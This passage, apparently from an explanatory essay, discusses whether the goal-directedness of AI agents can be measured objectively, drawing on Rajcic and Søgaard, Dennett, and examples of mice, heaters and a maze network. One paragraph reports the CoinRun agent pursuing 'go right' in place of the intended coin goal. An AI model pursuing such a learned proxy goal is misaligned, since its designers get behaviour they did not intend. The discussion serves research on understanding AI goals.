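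### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result always depends on how the evaluator has defined goals, agents and the environment. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They also point out a tension in measures based on Dennett's view. Dennett allows several attributions to be equally valid, each making good predictions in its own context, but measuring *the* goal of a system requires a single correct attribution.

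They add that most measures treat the agent as if it were alone. Suppose two mice smell the same cheese and can watch each other. If the first moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated this. Modelling such reasoning soon requires too much computation. An evaluator can simplify the problem by fixing one mouse's policy and scoring the other against it, but the score then applies only while that policy stays the same.

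The scores are therefore relative, but not subjective. Speed is also relative, since a passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train going at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track, and anyone can check both figures. Similarly, the mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five has a maximum entropy goal-directedness of 0.19 for "the cheese", given the variables and the utility function. Another evaluator who uses the same variables and utility function will get the same number, even if he would have preferred others.

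This reply shows that each score is a fact, but not that any candidate goal is the system's own. To test whether one is, an evaluator can compare how well the candidates predict the system's behaviour in new conditions, since two attributions that are equally valid in one context may not be in a wider one. After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, "go right" described the CoinRun agent much better than "get the coin", regardless of which goal the researchers favoured.

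Testing a system in new conditions won't always identify a single goal. The maze network goes for the cheese in some situations and the corner in others, so asking which is its real goal may be a mistake. New conditions also can't distinguish a heating system set to 20 °C from one set to 68 °F, since the two temperatures are the same. Whether those systems have different goals depends on whether a goal is an inner state or a way of predicting behaviour. Inspecting the systems can't resolve that question, because people on both sides of it already agree about what is inside.

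Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to treating these scores as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only in suitable settings. But they would prefer to study how agents behave together in realistic simulations, without first attributing goals to them. They acknowledge the convincing objection that today's simulations may not resemble future conditions, because people will keep finding new uses for AI agents. Anyone who relies on a simulation then has to judge how the agents will behave in situations that it didn't include, and a well-tested hypothesis about their goals is one of the few things that could help.
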